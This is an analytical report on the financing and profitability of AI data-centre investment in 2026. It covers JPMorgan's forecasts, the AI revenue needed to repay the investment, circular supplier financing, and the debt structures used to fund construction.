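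Both percentages are rough. They may be too low because the spending includes data centres that have not opened yet, Amazon's warehouses and satellites, and the computers behind Google Search. But Google's percentage may also be too high, because Alphabet does not charge the cost of developing its general AI models to its Cloud division. Those costs are part of the reason Alphabet's total operating income in the quarter was $9.7 billion lower than the combined profit of its Cloud division and its Services division, which includes Search and YouTube.

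The calculation also depends on how long chips last, because operating income is calculated after depreciation. Over five years, $100 of chips costs $20 a year in depreciation; over three years, it costs $33. The extra $13 a year would eliminate a 12% return on the chips. Buildings and power equipment last longer, so the effect on the whole investment would be smaller. Even so, overestimating how long chips last could eliminate the profit on a hyperscaler's AI spending while only slightly reducing its total profit.

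### JPMorgan's October calculation

In October 2026 JPMorgan answered worries about funding with a calculation for the whole technology industry. According to *摩根大通：新云厂商融资承压难撼AI基建周期* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the bank expected listed technology companies worldwide to bring in about $2.2 trillion of operating cash flow that year and spend about $1.8 trillion on capex and research, leaving a surplus of about $400 billion. On this view, the industry as a whole does not need outside money; it borrows because companies keep buying back their own shares, which they could stop doing for a time if lenders became nervous.

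Subtracting research from operating cash flow is odd, because companies normally deduct most research costs in calculating that figure. Meta's $20.1 billion of research and development in the third quarter, for example, had already reduced its operating cash flow. If the bank subtracted research again, it counted those costs twice, and the true surplus is larger than $400 billion. But it may have added research back to cash flow before making the comparison.

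JPMorgan also tested what would happen if spending grew 25% a year and cash flow only 20% a year until 2030. It found that a small surplus would remain. The arithmetic is correct if growth starts from the 2026 figures:

| Year | Cash flow | Capex and research | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2,200 billion | $1,800 billion | $400 billion |
| 2027 | $2,640 billion | $2,250 billion | $390 billion |
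| 2028 | $3,168 billion | $2,813 billion | $356 billion |
| 2029 | $3,802 billion | $3,516 billion | $286 billion |
| 2030 | $4,562 billion | $4,395 billion | $167 billion |

One more year of growth at the same rates would produce a deficit of $19 billion. The result is also sensitive to small changes in these rates. If spending grew 30% a year, or cash flow only 15%, the deficit would begin in 2029.

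The stress case is mild for 2027. It assumes that spending by the whole industry rises by $450 billion, the same increase that JPMorgan's June forecast gave for the hyperscalers alone. If that forecast held, the stress case would include no increase in anyone else's spending on factories or research. But hyperscalers spent more in 2026 than the bank had forecast, so their increase in 2027 may be smaller. By 2030 the stress case is much more severe than the bank's forecast, in which growth in AI spending slows sharply after 2027.

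The explanation about buybacks fits the industry's total better than it fits the companies with the largest deficits. Free cash flow is calculated before buybacks, so a company whose free cash flow is negative cannot close the gap by stopping them. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter but still sold $28.7 billion of bonds and other notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, more than enough to cover its shortfall. Among the four companies, the explanation works best for Microsoft, which could pay for its buybacks from its own cash.

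Industry-wide totals also don't show which companies have the money. When Amazon buys chips from Nvidia, the payment is capex for Amazon and, after Nvidia's costs, adds to Nvidia's operating cash flow. Suppose a cloud company brings in $100 billion and spends $150 billion, while its chip supplier brings in $70 billion, mostly from that customer, and spends $10 billion. Together they have a surplus of $10 billion, but the cloud company is $50 billion short. The supplier's surplus belongs to different shareholders, and the cloud company can use it only if the supplier lends to it, invests in it or lets it pay later.

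JPMorgan suggested an arrangement of this kind for neoclouds, which account for only about $80 billion of the $1.8 trillion in spending. Chipmakers with spare cash could help fund them, or hyperscalers could take over their building plans. The industry probably has enough cash for that. Supporting the hyperscalers in the same way would be a much larger commitment, and it would tie the chipmakers more closely to their biggest customers. If AI demand disappointed, a chipmaker would lose sales just as its loans to those customers and investments in them lost value. The surplus in JPMorgan's calculation would shrink too, because part of it comes from chips that the cloud companies buy by running deficits.

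## Whether AI revenue can repay the investment

Technology companies can pass money among themselves for years, but data centres repay their cost only if customers outside the industry eventually pay enough for AI. In November 2025, seven months before the outlook that Fortune covered, JPMorgan's analysts estimated how much those customers would need to pay.

### JPMorgan's own test

JPMorgan analysts calculated that a 10% return on the AI investments they forecast through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity". Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* took the passage from a post on X by the analyst Max Weinbach, who had a copy of the research. In January 2026, Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, also cited the figure on the bank's public website and attributed it to a research note of 10 November 2025, *AI Capex – Financing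 the Investment Cycle*. She thought the target might be feasible but called it "a high bar" that assumes sustained, broad adoption.

Aliaga described the $650 billion as the revenue needed for "current AI investments", which suggests data centres that companies had already built. But the analysts' wording covers everything they expected builders to spend by 2030, about $5.1 trillion.

They also expressed the sum as $34.72 a month from every iPhone user, or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber. Both comparisons are roughly correct. At those rates, about 1.5 billion iPhone users would pay $625 billion a year, and 300 million Netflix subscribers would pay $648 billion.

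Neither public account gives the assumed running costs, but they can be estimated. A 10% return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year, which leaves $140 billion, or 22% of the $650 billion revenue, for electricity, staff and other running costs. This leaves nothing for replacing equipment, so the calculation works only if the assets last forever.

### How asset lives change the answer

The yearly cash that an investment must earn follows the same formula as the payments on a fixed-rate loan. If K is the sum invested, r the yearly return and L the life of the assets in years, the cash needed each year is

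K·r / (1 − (1+r)^−L)

A dollar received n years from now is worth 1/(1+r)^n dollars today. The formula gives the fixed yearly payment that, over L years, has a total present value of K. When L is very large, the denominator is close to 1 and the payment falls toward K·r, which is the case JPMorgan used.

The table applies the formula to the June estimate of $5.5 trillion at a 10% return. The formula gives cash after running costs, so the last column adds those costs in the same proportion as JPMorgan's test.

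| Life of the assets | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| For ever | $550 billion | $700 billion |
| Ten years | $895 billion | $1,140 billion |
| Six years | $1,263 billion | $1,610 billion |
| Six years for chips, 20 for the rest | $980 billion | $1,250 billion |

The last row is the most realistic. It uses JPMorgan's forecast of about $3 trillion for chips and essential hardware, and assumes the other $2.5 trillion buys buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. The revenue needed is then almost twice the $650 billion in the bank's test, mostly because chips wear out or become obsolete.

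How long an asset lasts can matter more than the return investors demand. Even if investors wanted only their money back over six years, they would need $917 billion a year.

The formula counts the $5.5 trillion all at once, but companies are spending it over about five years, so they don't need $1,250 billion of revenue a year until around 2030. On the same assumptions, the $650 billion that JPMorgan expected hyperscalers to spend in 2026 would need to bring in about $150 billion of revenue a year.

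### What customers were paying in autumn 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told investors that its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Annualised revenue is a short period's sales scaled up to a full year. Press reports a few weeks earlier had put the figure near $70 billion, mostly because they defined revenue differently. The higher figure, $68 billion, included the gross sales of OpenAI's partners, according to 信報's *OpenAI披露年化收入僅500億美元 低於早前預期*. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as revenue and OpenAI does not, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), so investors had raised OpenAI's figure to compare the two companies.

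The broader definition suits the required-revenue test because the test concerns what final customers pay. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The two companies' customers were therefore paying about $136 billion a year. That is close to the $150 billion needed for one year's spending, but only about a ninth of the $1,250 billion needed by 2030.

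The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic makes the larger sum, $1,250 billion, look less remote. In November 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was reportedly $20 billion, and Anthropic had taken in only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of that year. For the two companies to reach $1,250 billion by themselves in four years, they would have to grow by 74% a year, or about 15% a quarter. Anthropic grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down sharply from 144% in the second but still three times the required pace. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

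However, AI developers pass only part of their revenue to data centre owners. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure equalled 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from about twice its revenue a year earlier, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The rest has to cover staff, other costs and any profit. If only 55 cents of every $1 from customers went to data centres, customers would have to spend about $2.3 trillion a year, and the two developers' sales would have to double every year until 2030.

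Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, however, Microsoft and Google also sell AI directly, and Meta uses it to sell more advertising. Outsiders cannot calculate these companies' total AI revenue. Michael Cembalest, a senior investment strategist at JPMorgan, wrote in January that Microsoft seemed to be the only hyperscaler that disclosed its AI revenue (Cembalest 2026, *Smothering Heights*).

It is now clearer whether AI companies make money on each sale. Aliaga wrote in January that many leading models lost money on every interaction. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026 and received $16.28 billion in revenue. At Anthropic, at least, answering customers' requests is very profitable, and most of the money goes to developing the next model.

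Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, so revenue rose by $5.4 billion instead of about $6 billion. That reduction is small so far, but customers can use far more AI without paying proportionally more for it.

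Surveys and market forecasts give much larger numbers than company accounts. In October, JPMorgan cited survey evidence that large companies worldwide might spend up to $1.5 trillion on AI in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. That would already exceed the $1,250 billion in the table. But the survey figure is about eleven times what customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so it probably includes a lot of spending that doesn't go to data centres, such as consultants, ordinary software with AI features and companies' own equipment.

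In December 2025 UBS raised its estimate of AI's revenue potential to $3.1 trillion by 2030 (*AI should continue to power equity performance*). This is an estimate of the market that sellers could address, which is usually much larger than what they end up selling. UBS also cited a study in which early adopters reported returns of about $3.70 for every $1 invested, but Microsoft, which sells AI, commissioned the study.

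The $1,250 billion is large relative to existing software budgets. Aliaga reported that large firms spend roughly $1,000 to $3,500 a year on software for each employee. At the top of that range, $1,250 billion would be the entire software budget for about 360 million workers. Companies could shift some of the $1,250 billion from older software, but most of it would have to be new spending.

### Backlog and the few customers behind it

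JPMorgan's strategists often cite backlog as evidence of demand. In August, Gupta and Roberts put the top cloud providers' backlog near $1.7 trillion and their annual cloud revenue growth at 48%. They argued that AI had begun to fund its own expansion, because when customers renew expiring contracts at higher prices, cash from operations rises and can pay for more of the construction.

Later that month *Rates, war and AI* (2026), from the bank's consumer arm, Chase, compared growth at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Their backlog had risen by more than 150% in a year, while capex had risen by 94% and cloud revenue by 51%. Chase concluded that demand was growing faster than spending, which would support the view that companies are building for real customers.

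The comparison is weaker than it looks because capex is money spent during one period, whereas backlog is a running total of contracts that may last many years. One very large contract can raise backlog sharply even if the customer pays nothing for some time. Spread evenly over five years, the $1.7 trillion backlog would provide $340 billion a year, a little over a quarter of the revenue in the last row of the table, and some of that would come from ordinary cloud services.

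A large part of the backlog also depends on very few customers. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, but must pay even for capacity it leaves idle. These commitments total $276.2 billion, about 16% of the August backlog. The share is approximate because Anthropic may have signed some of the contracts after August.

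OpenAI's commitments to corporate partners were even larger. In January, Cembalest put them at $1.4 trillion, when the company was on track for only $10 billion to $20 billion of revenue. It had promised Oracle $60 billion a year for facilities that Oracle had not yet built. That $60 billion is still more than OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026, excluding sales by its partners.

Neoclouds also depend on a few buyers. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that one customer accounted for 30% of CoreWeave's revenue in the September quarter, and one customer accounted for 33% at its competitor Nebius. The companies' filings identify such customers only by a letter.

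The developers have made firm commitments to spend, but their customers have committed to very little. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. In June, its backlog of contracted sales was about $10.8 billion. Most of its sales are to businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to companies that agree to minimum spending over several years.

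If Anthropic had to pay the $895.4 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $68 billion. It could easily pay that if revenue kept growing at its recent rate. If growth stopped, it could not, and cloud companies could no longer rely on their contracts with it. Anthropic does have $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to draw on.

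Investors already treat a few developers as a measure of the whole industry. On 8 October, when the Financial Times reported OpenAI's lower revenue figure, CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% during the day and Oracle's by 6%. Investors had learned only that a widely repeated figure was based on a broader definition of revenue, and OpenAI's customers had not reduced their spending.

### Money that goes round in a circle

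The dependence is harder to judge when the supplier has also funded the customer. In circular financing, a supplier lends money to a customer or buys its shares, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which then buys $10 billion of its chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of new sales, but so far it has exchanged its chips for a stake in the developer. An outsider can see from the sale that the chipmaker believes in the developer, but can learn very little about demand from anyone else.

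*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a deal of this type in Anthropic's filings. Broadcom, one of Anthropic's chip suppliers, agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, to cover Anthropic's rent for chips. Anthropic does not pay the 9% interest in cash each year. Instead, the interest is added to the debt and itself earns interest. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. The arrangement lets Anthropic use chips before its customers have paid for them, but Broadcom could lose money if those customers never pay.

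Several companies have more than one role. Amazon, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of the company's non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

Outsiders have trouble tracing all these links. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in a later article also called *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. The two sides named each other in only four. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion, so the size of even a known link can depend on who estimates it.

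Such deals can be reasonable. Suppliers have long lent to customers who need expensive equipment before they can earn anything from it. A supplier may also understand the customer's business better than a bank does, and it can set conditions. Google, for example, can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Circular funding is harmless if enough money also comes from outside, and Anthropic's $17 billion of quarterly revenue suggests that a lot does.

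Nvidia defended itself on similar grounds in a memo to analysts in November 2025. As Cembalest summarised it, Nvidia had invested $4.7 billion in private companies that year, only 3% of its revenue. It argued that those companies raised most of their capital from other investors and earned most of their revenue from other customers. It also noted that its customers paid their bills after 53 days on average, so it was not giving them long-term credit.

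That defence was stronger in 2025 than a year later. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) reported that neoclouds and leading AI developers bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in its most recent quarter, or 44.1% of the total. Tunguz argued that these buyers need Nvidia's financial support, and that their share had slipped from 45.3% as Nvidia tightened its terms. The small drop suggests that most of the demand remained after the change. A single quarter is weak evidence, though, because customers often order equipment long before they receive it.

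### Whether $15 million creates $25 million

In JPMorgan's June outlook, Estrada reported that in some cases an investment of $15 million per megawatt had raised a company's market capitalisation, the total value of its shares, by $25 million. If the extra value is real, building a data centre in such cases makes shareholders richer immediately.

The size of the claimed gain depends on where the $15 million came from. If the company sold new shares, investors value the new megawatt at $25 million, and existing shareholders gain $10 million. If the company borrowed the money or used its own cash, investors must value the megawatt at $40 million, because the total value of its shares rose by $25 million even after they allowed for the debt or the spent cash. JPMorgan's analysts expected builders to borrow more than 85% of project costs on average, so the true value may be nearer $40 million.

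Suppose a tenant leases the data centre for 15 years, as at Beacon Point, and the building is worth nothing afterwards. By the loan formula, each megawatt must then earn about $2 million a year after running costs to return 10% on $15 million. To be worth $25 million to an investor who wants the same return, it must earn $3.3 million a year, and to be worth $40 million, $5.3 million.

A lower required return can't explain the difference, because $2 million a year for 15 years would be worth $25 million only to investors who accepted about 2% a year, well below what US government bonds paid in 2026. The higher value makes sense if rents are far above the cost of building, or if the site has hard-to-get access to electricity and room to expand. A building that stays useful for more than 15 years would also be worth more. But JLL estimated the real-estate value at only about $12 million per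 megawatt.

The $25 million therefore measures what investors believed when they bought the shares. It could turn out to be correct, and signed leases at high rents would be good evidence for it. But the example comes from "some cases", and cases in which the market barely reacted to an expansion would not have been used to make the point. Share prices can also change quickly while the data centres and their leases stay the same, as happened on 8 October.

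If investors add $25 million to a company's value whenever it announces $15 million of building, its managers have a strong reason to announce more, whether or not they expect enough customers. Rising share prices can then help cause overbuilding, even though each company sees them as a sign of demand.

### Cembalest's "metaverse moment"

Cembalest, whose outlook came from the bank's asset and wealth management business, was more cautious about hyperscalers' profits than the analysts Fortune quoted. In January he warned of a "metaverse moment", a reference to Meta's costly project to build virtual worlds. The Magnificent 7's share prices fell by about half in 2022. He noted that four hyperscalers had spent $1.3 trillion on capex and research since late 2022, and asked whether profits would eventually match that spending. He considered this the most immediate of the four main risks he saw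 for the largest technology companies.

He wrote that the hyperscalers might need to show a clearer path to profit on AI during 2026 to justify their share prices. Since then, profits at Amazon's and Google's cloud divisions have risen quickly, which he would count in their favour, but free cash flow has turned negative at three of the four companies.

To explain the optimists' case, Cembalest also imagined 5 billion people each using 1.6 million tokens of AI a day. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Serving these people would take 23 to 92 gigawatts of computing capacity. That could fill much of the 122 gigawatts that JPMorgan's analysts expected builders to add, even without counting use by businesses and governments or the training of new models.

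But full data centres may still not earn enough revenue. Cembalest estimated that this much use would cost each person about $300 a month at the prices of the time, or $18 trillion a year in total. Few people could afford $300 a month. To raise $1.25 trillion a year, each of them would need to pay about $21 a month, 93% less. Token prices could fall that far, since they had already dropped by a factor of at least 240. But the cost of serving each token would also have to fall for the data centres to make a profit.

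### Productivity and customers' willingness to pay

Businesses will keep paying for AI only if it saves or earns them more than it costs. Surveys from 2025 gave conflicting results on whether it did. Cembalest compared an MIT report, which found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, with a Wharton business school survey, in which about three-quarters of senior managers reported a positive return. The MIT report drew on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 leaders, while Wharton surveyed 801 managers at large American companies. Neither measured profits directly, and both predate the much more capable models of 2026.

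National statistics are a stricter test. In Cembalest's figures, productivity at American non-financial companies grew by 1.1% a year from early 2016 to early 2020 and by 3.1% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025. He warned that the faster growth might be entirely coincidental. The economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026.

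Customers could still repay the investment even if Furman is right. Revenue of $1,250 billion a year would be roughly 1% of the world's output. If customers paid AI companies a quarter of their gains, AI would have to raise output by about 4%, which is a large increase but would be spread over several years. Economists would be able to see an increase that large clearly in the statistics, but by late 2026 they could not yet do so.

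The timing of AI revenue may matter as much as its size. In August 2025, Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan's private bank estimated that AI would take less than seven years to boost productivity, as Ma (2025) reported in Fortune. Companies that depreciate their chips over six years will have written off those bought in 2026 by 2032, about when the seven years end. If the gains take that long, much of the revenue they produce will go towards paying for the next generation of chips.

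## How $4.1 trillion of debt would pay for data centres

Builders pay for a data centre years before its customers can repay them. In June 2026, JPMorgan's credit strategists expected borrowing to cover about three-quarters of the $5.5 trillion cost. According to 金融界, they divided the total among six sources of funding.

| Source | Amount | Share of total | Debt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade bonds | $2.1 trillion | 38% | Yes |
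| Alternative capital, such as private credit | $1.4 trillion | 25% | Yes |
| Leveraged finance | $350 billion | 6% | Yes |
| Securitised products | $300 billion | 5% | Yes |
| Companies' own cash | $1 trillion | 18% | No |
| New equity | $400 billion | 7% | No |

The four kinds of debt add up to $4.15 trillion and the whole table to $5.55 trillion, slightly more than the bank's totals because of rounding.

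Leveraged finance means loans to riskier borrowers and bonds they issue. In April 2026, for example, CoreWeave sold $1.75 billion of ordinary notes and $3.5 billion of convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. J.P. Morgan led the sale. Private credit is money that investment funds lend directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds.

The $1.4 trillion of alternative capital is the least certain figure. It is what builders would still need after using every other source, so it doesn't measure how much private lenders are willing to provide. Dulake said on J.P. Morgan's podcast that private credit was going through "something of a stress test". Individual investors were pulling money out of the funds, and some software companies might struggle to repay their loans. He thought the problems were manageable.

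The June plan relied on debt much more than the November 2025 one. In November, the same strategists expected $1.5 trillion of high-grade bonds, $150 billion of leveraged finance and up to $40 billion a year of securitised products, which left a gap of $1.4 trillion for private credit and governments to help fill. Debt would therefore cover at most $3.25 trillion, or 64%, of the $5.1 trillion total. By June the total had risen by $400 billion but the debt by about $900 billion, so the strategists expected owners to contribute roughly $450 billion less of their own money.

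The $1 trillion of cash looks low. Estrada reported that JPMorgan expected hyperscalers to spend $650 billion on capex in 2026 and to sell bonds worth $150 billion in the United States and $100 billion abroad. If the other $400 billion came mostly from their own cash, at that rate they would use up the $1 trillion meant for five years in about two and a half. JPMorgan may have expected a rapid switch from cash to debt, or counted some of the capex elsewhere. Its November 2026 forecast relied less on debt, with equity, mostly companies' own cash, providing $2.9 trillion of a $7 trillion total, according to 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026).

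### A hyperscaler's own bond

In October 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of its own bonds, and a venture it partly owns sold another $27.3 billion to build Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana.

The $30 billion sale is the simpler of the two. Investors lent Meta the money, and Meta promised to pay interest and repay the principal on fixed dates. A company can spend money raised this way on buildings, power or chips, and repayment does not depend on any one project.

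If one of Meta's data centres stands empty, Meta still owes its bondholders the full amount, and its shareholders bear the loss. Bondholders lose money only if the whole company, including its advertising business, cannot pay. The full debt appears on Meta's balance sheet.

### A bond that a tenant's rent repays

Many developers borrow through a separate company that owns a single project. For a 974-megawatt campus in Michigan, the developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone set up RD Michigan Property Owner I, which sold $14 billion of notes. The rating agency KBRA (2026) rated the notes BBB, one step above the lowest investment grade.

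The noteholders' money pays for construction. Oracle has leased all four buildings, and its parent company guarantees the rent. The leases are "triple-net", meaning that Oracle also pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance, so nearly all the rent can go towards the debt. Rent starts on a fixed date, and a delay in finishing a building does not allow Oracle to end its lease. The project company pays the noteholders first, and its owners keep what remains.

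KBRA expects the project's income to average only 1.14 times its debt payments, so a lasting fall in income of more than about 12% would leave it unable to make them. But the original leases run long enough to repay the notes even if Oracle never renews them.

The noteholders' main risk is therefore Oracle. KBRA could lower the notes' rating if Oracle's credit weakens. If Oracle stopped paying, the owners would lose their stake first. The noteholders would then lose whatever they could not recover from Oracle's guarantee and a sale of the campus. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the deal, says the rating of such a bond is, in substance, a rating of the lease.

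Bonds for a project with a weaker tenant can be much riskier. According to Clifford Chance, the bonds are high-yield when the tenant has no credit rating and no hyperscaler fully guarantees the rent. Their holders bear the risk that construction fails or that the building is worth little when the lease ends.

### What stays off the balance sheet

Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the Hyperion venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Meta (2025). Meta wanted to be able to leave early, so its leases initially last only four years, with options to extend them. To reassure the lenders, Meta gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover part of the loss if the campus has fallen in value when Meta leaves. The guarantee is capped and covers the first 16 years.

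Suppose Meta had guaranteed that the campus would be worth $20 billion and left when it was worth $14 billion. Meta would pay the venture the $6 billion difference. If the cap on that payment were $4 billion, the venture's owners would bear the other $2 billion first, and then its lenders.

Such guarantees are spreading because hyperscalers increasingly want leases of about five years instead of the traditional 10 to 15, as GlobeSt (2026) reported. A shorter lease lets the tenant move when technology changes, and the guarantee shifts some of the landlord's risk back to the tenant.

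Meta does not count the venture's $27.3 billion of debt as its own. A company must include another entity's debts if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to that entity's performance, and Meta concluded that it lacked this power. Its auditor, EY, accepted the conclusion but called checking it "especially challenging", according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). Meta also reported that it could lose up to $45.95 billion on the venture. Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs* explains that this figure exceeds the debt because it includes lease commitments and future funding.

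IFR's commentary pointed out that Meta paid more to borrow this way than it would have on its own bonds, though it had no obvious need to hide debt. Some of the extra cost paid for the right to leave after four years.

Ordinary leases also stay off the balance sheet until they begin, which for a new data centre can be years after the tenant signs. Moody's Ratings (2026) calculated that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to $969 billion of future lease payments by the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier. The $662 billion equalled 113% of the companies' debt, as Moody's measures it.

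Much of this will reach the balance sheets as the buildings open. But a tenant usually records rent only for the years it is reasonably certain to stay, and a guarantee only when it will probably have to pay. A four-year lease on a building that Meta uses for 16 years can therefore leave most of the eventual cost unrecorded at the start. According to IFR (2026), Moody's warned that companies using leases this way risked a "material" deterioration in their credit, which put it at odds with its rival S&P.

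Adding these lease commitments to JPMorgan's $4.1 trillion would count many buildings twice, because developers will use the rent to repay debt already in the forecast. But the commitments show that hyperscalers' cash backs far more borrowing than their own bonds.

### How securitisation works

Developers often fund construction with a short-term loan from a bank or private lender, then refinance it once the tenant has moved in. One way to refinance is securitisation, in which the owner transfers completed data centres and their leases to a company set up for the purpose. That company sells bonds, repays the construction loan with the proceeds, and pays the bondholders from the rent.

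The company that owns the data centres usually sells several classes of bond with different levels of risk. Suppose a group of data centres is worth $1 billion. The company sells $600 million of senior bonds, which it must repay first, and $150 million of junior bonds. The owner's equity is the remaining $250 million. If the tenant leaves and the buildings sell for only $650 million, the senior bondholders recover everything. The junior bondholders get $50 million and lose $100 million, while the owner loses the whole $250 million. The tenant owes nothing on the bonds, so only its lease affects its balance sheet.

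The market would have to grow quickly to supply JPMorgan's $300 billion, or $60 billion a year. 华尔街见闻 reports that in roughly the first eight months of 2026, developers sold $11.6 billion of bonds backed by data centres and their leases, and $4.9 billion backed by mortgages on individual properties. That is less than half the necessary pace. Some of the $300 billion would replace construction loans instead of paying for new buildings, so a forecast that counted both the loans and the bonds would overstate how much construction the debt could fund.

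Replacing the construction loan is also a risk. Lending experts at a 2025 conference said many data centre loans last three years and require only interest payments until the end, when the borrower must repay the full principal, according to S&P Global (2025). They saw no problem for hyperscalers but were unsure who would refinance projects with smaller tenants if something went wrong.

### What a high loan-to-cost ratio means

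A project's loan-to-cost ratio is the share of its cost that is borrowed. The higher the ratio, the less equity the owners put in to absorb losses before the lenders lose anything. The next table shows three ways to pay for a $15 billion site. The last column assumes that the site earns 10% of its cost each year after running costs, the loan charges 6% interest, and the owners do not yet have to repay principal.

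| Loan-to-cost ratio | Loan | Equity | Fall in value that wipes out the equity | Owners' yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $9 billion | $6 billion | 40% | 16% |
| 85% | $12.75 billion | $2.25 billion | 15% | 33% |
| 95% | $14.25 billion | $0.75 billion | 5% | 86% |

Borrowing more doubles the owners' return between the first row and the second, but it also makes them more vulnerable to a drop in the site's income. If that income halved, owners with a 60% loan would still earn 3.5%, but those with an 85% loan would lose money.

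JPMorgan reported average ratios above 85%, which Estrada attributed to favourable credit conditions and "perceived value creation". Lenders accept less protection when they are confident of repayment. They may also think a finished site is worth much more than it cost. In the bank's example, a $15 million investment added $25 million to a company's market value. If a site that cost $15 billion were worth $25 billion, a $12.75 billion loan would be 51% of its value, and the value could fall by almost half before the lenders lost anything.

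A sceptic would call this loose lending, because the extra protection exists only if the high valuation is right. At JLL's estimate of about $12 million per megawatt, a site that cost $15 million per megawatt would be worth less than a loan for 85% of its cost. Lenders also tend to be most generous late in a boom, when valuations are highest. By August, JPMorgan's analysts covering securitised mortgages had become more selective about even the top-rated data centre bonds because leverage had increased during the year, according to 华尔街见闻.

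The tenant and the lease matter more than the ratio of debt to cost. At Beacon Point, where debt covered 95% of the cost, the tenant is rated AA− or higher and must pay at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The project owes $4.25 billion at 6.129% interest, due in full by 2042, according to Hut 8 (2026). If it repaid the debt in equal instalments over the 15 years, it would pay about $440 million a year, including interest, and receive an average of at least $653 million a year in rent. The lenders could therefore recover their money even if the building were worthless at the end. They have no claim on Hut 8, so if the tenant stopped paying, they would have to rely on the project.

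Investors seem to distinguish between tenants. Hut 8's earlier River Bend project also borrowed 95% of its cost, according to the law firm Milbank (2026), but its interest rate spread over government bonds was about 0.2 percentage points higher than Beacon Point's. At River Bend, a hyperscaler guarantees the rent of an unrated tenant, while Beacon Point's highly rated tenant leases the site directly. Clifford Chance thought this probably contributed to Beacon Point's lower spread, though the timing and construction protections also differed.

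The ratio usually leaves out the chips. Experts at the conference that S&P Global summarised gave a typical ratio of about 80% for a hyperscaler's building, which costs about $15 million per megawatt. Chips and other equipment raise the cost to between $50 million and $100 million per megawatt. A loan for 80% of the building's cost, or $12 million per megawatt, would cover only 12% to 24% of that total. Beacon Point fits this pattern, since its total cost of about $4.5 billion for 352 megawatts is less than $13 million per megawatt.

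Loans for buildings cannot account for most of JPMorgan's $4.1 trillion. If developers borrowed 85% of $15 million for every megawatt in its 122-gigawatt forecast, they would owe about $1.6 trillion. The other $2.5 trillion would have to come from loans against chips, hyperscalers' own bonds, or other debt. Chips are harder to lend against because they lose value quickly, and the conference experts said banks must judge their value over about five years. Yet JPMorgan expected chip-backed lending to become the next major stage of AI finance and possibly reach trillions of dollars, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026).

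### Which companies borrow by choice

JPMorgan argued that hyperscalers were borrowing because debt was cheap and that they could reduce their debt later. 东方财富网 reported that the bank suspected they were saving their cash in case the economy weakened and interest rates jumped. Aliaga also said that long-term debt could be an attractive way to pay for data centres that last five or ten years or more, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026).

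JPMorgan's evidence is mostly about how much more the companies could borrow. Its fund-management arm thought six hyperscalers could comfortably add about $1.5 trillion of debt. ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026) reports that the bank's analysts put the figure at $1.7 trillion of high-grade debt before investors might worry about owning too much from a few companies. But a large borrowing capacity does not prove that the companies are borrowing by choice, because that requires being able to stop borrowing and still meet their obligations.

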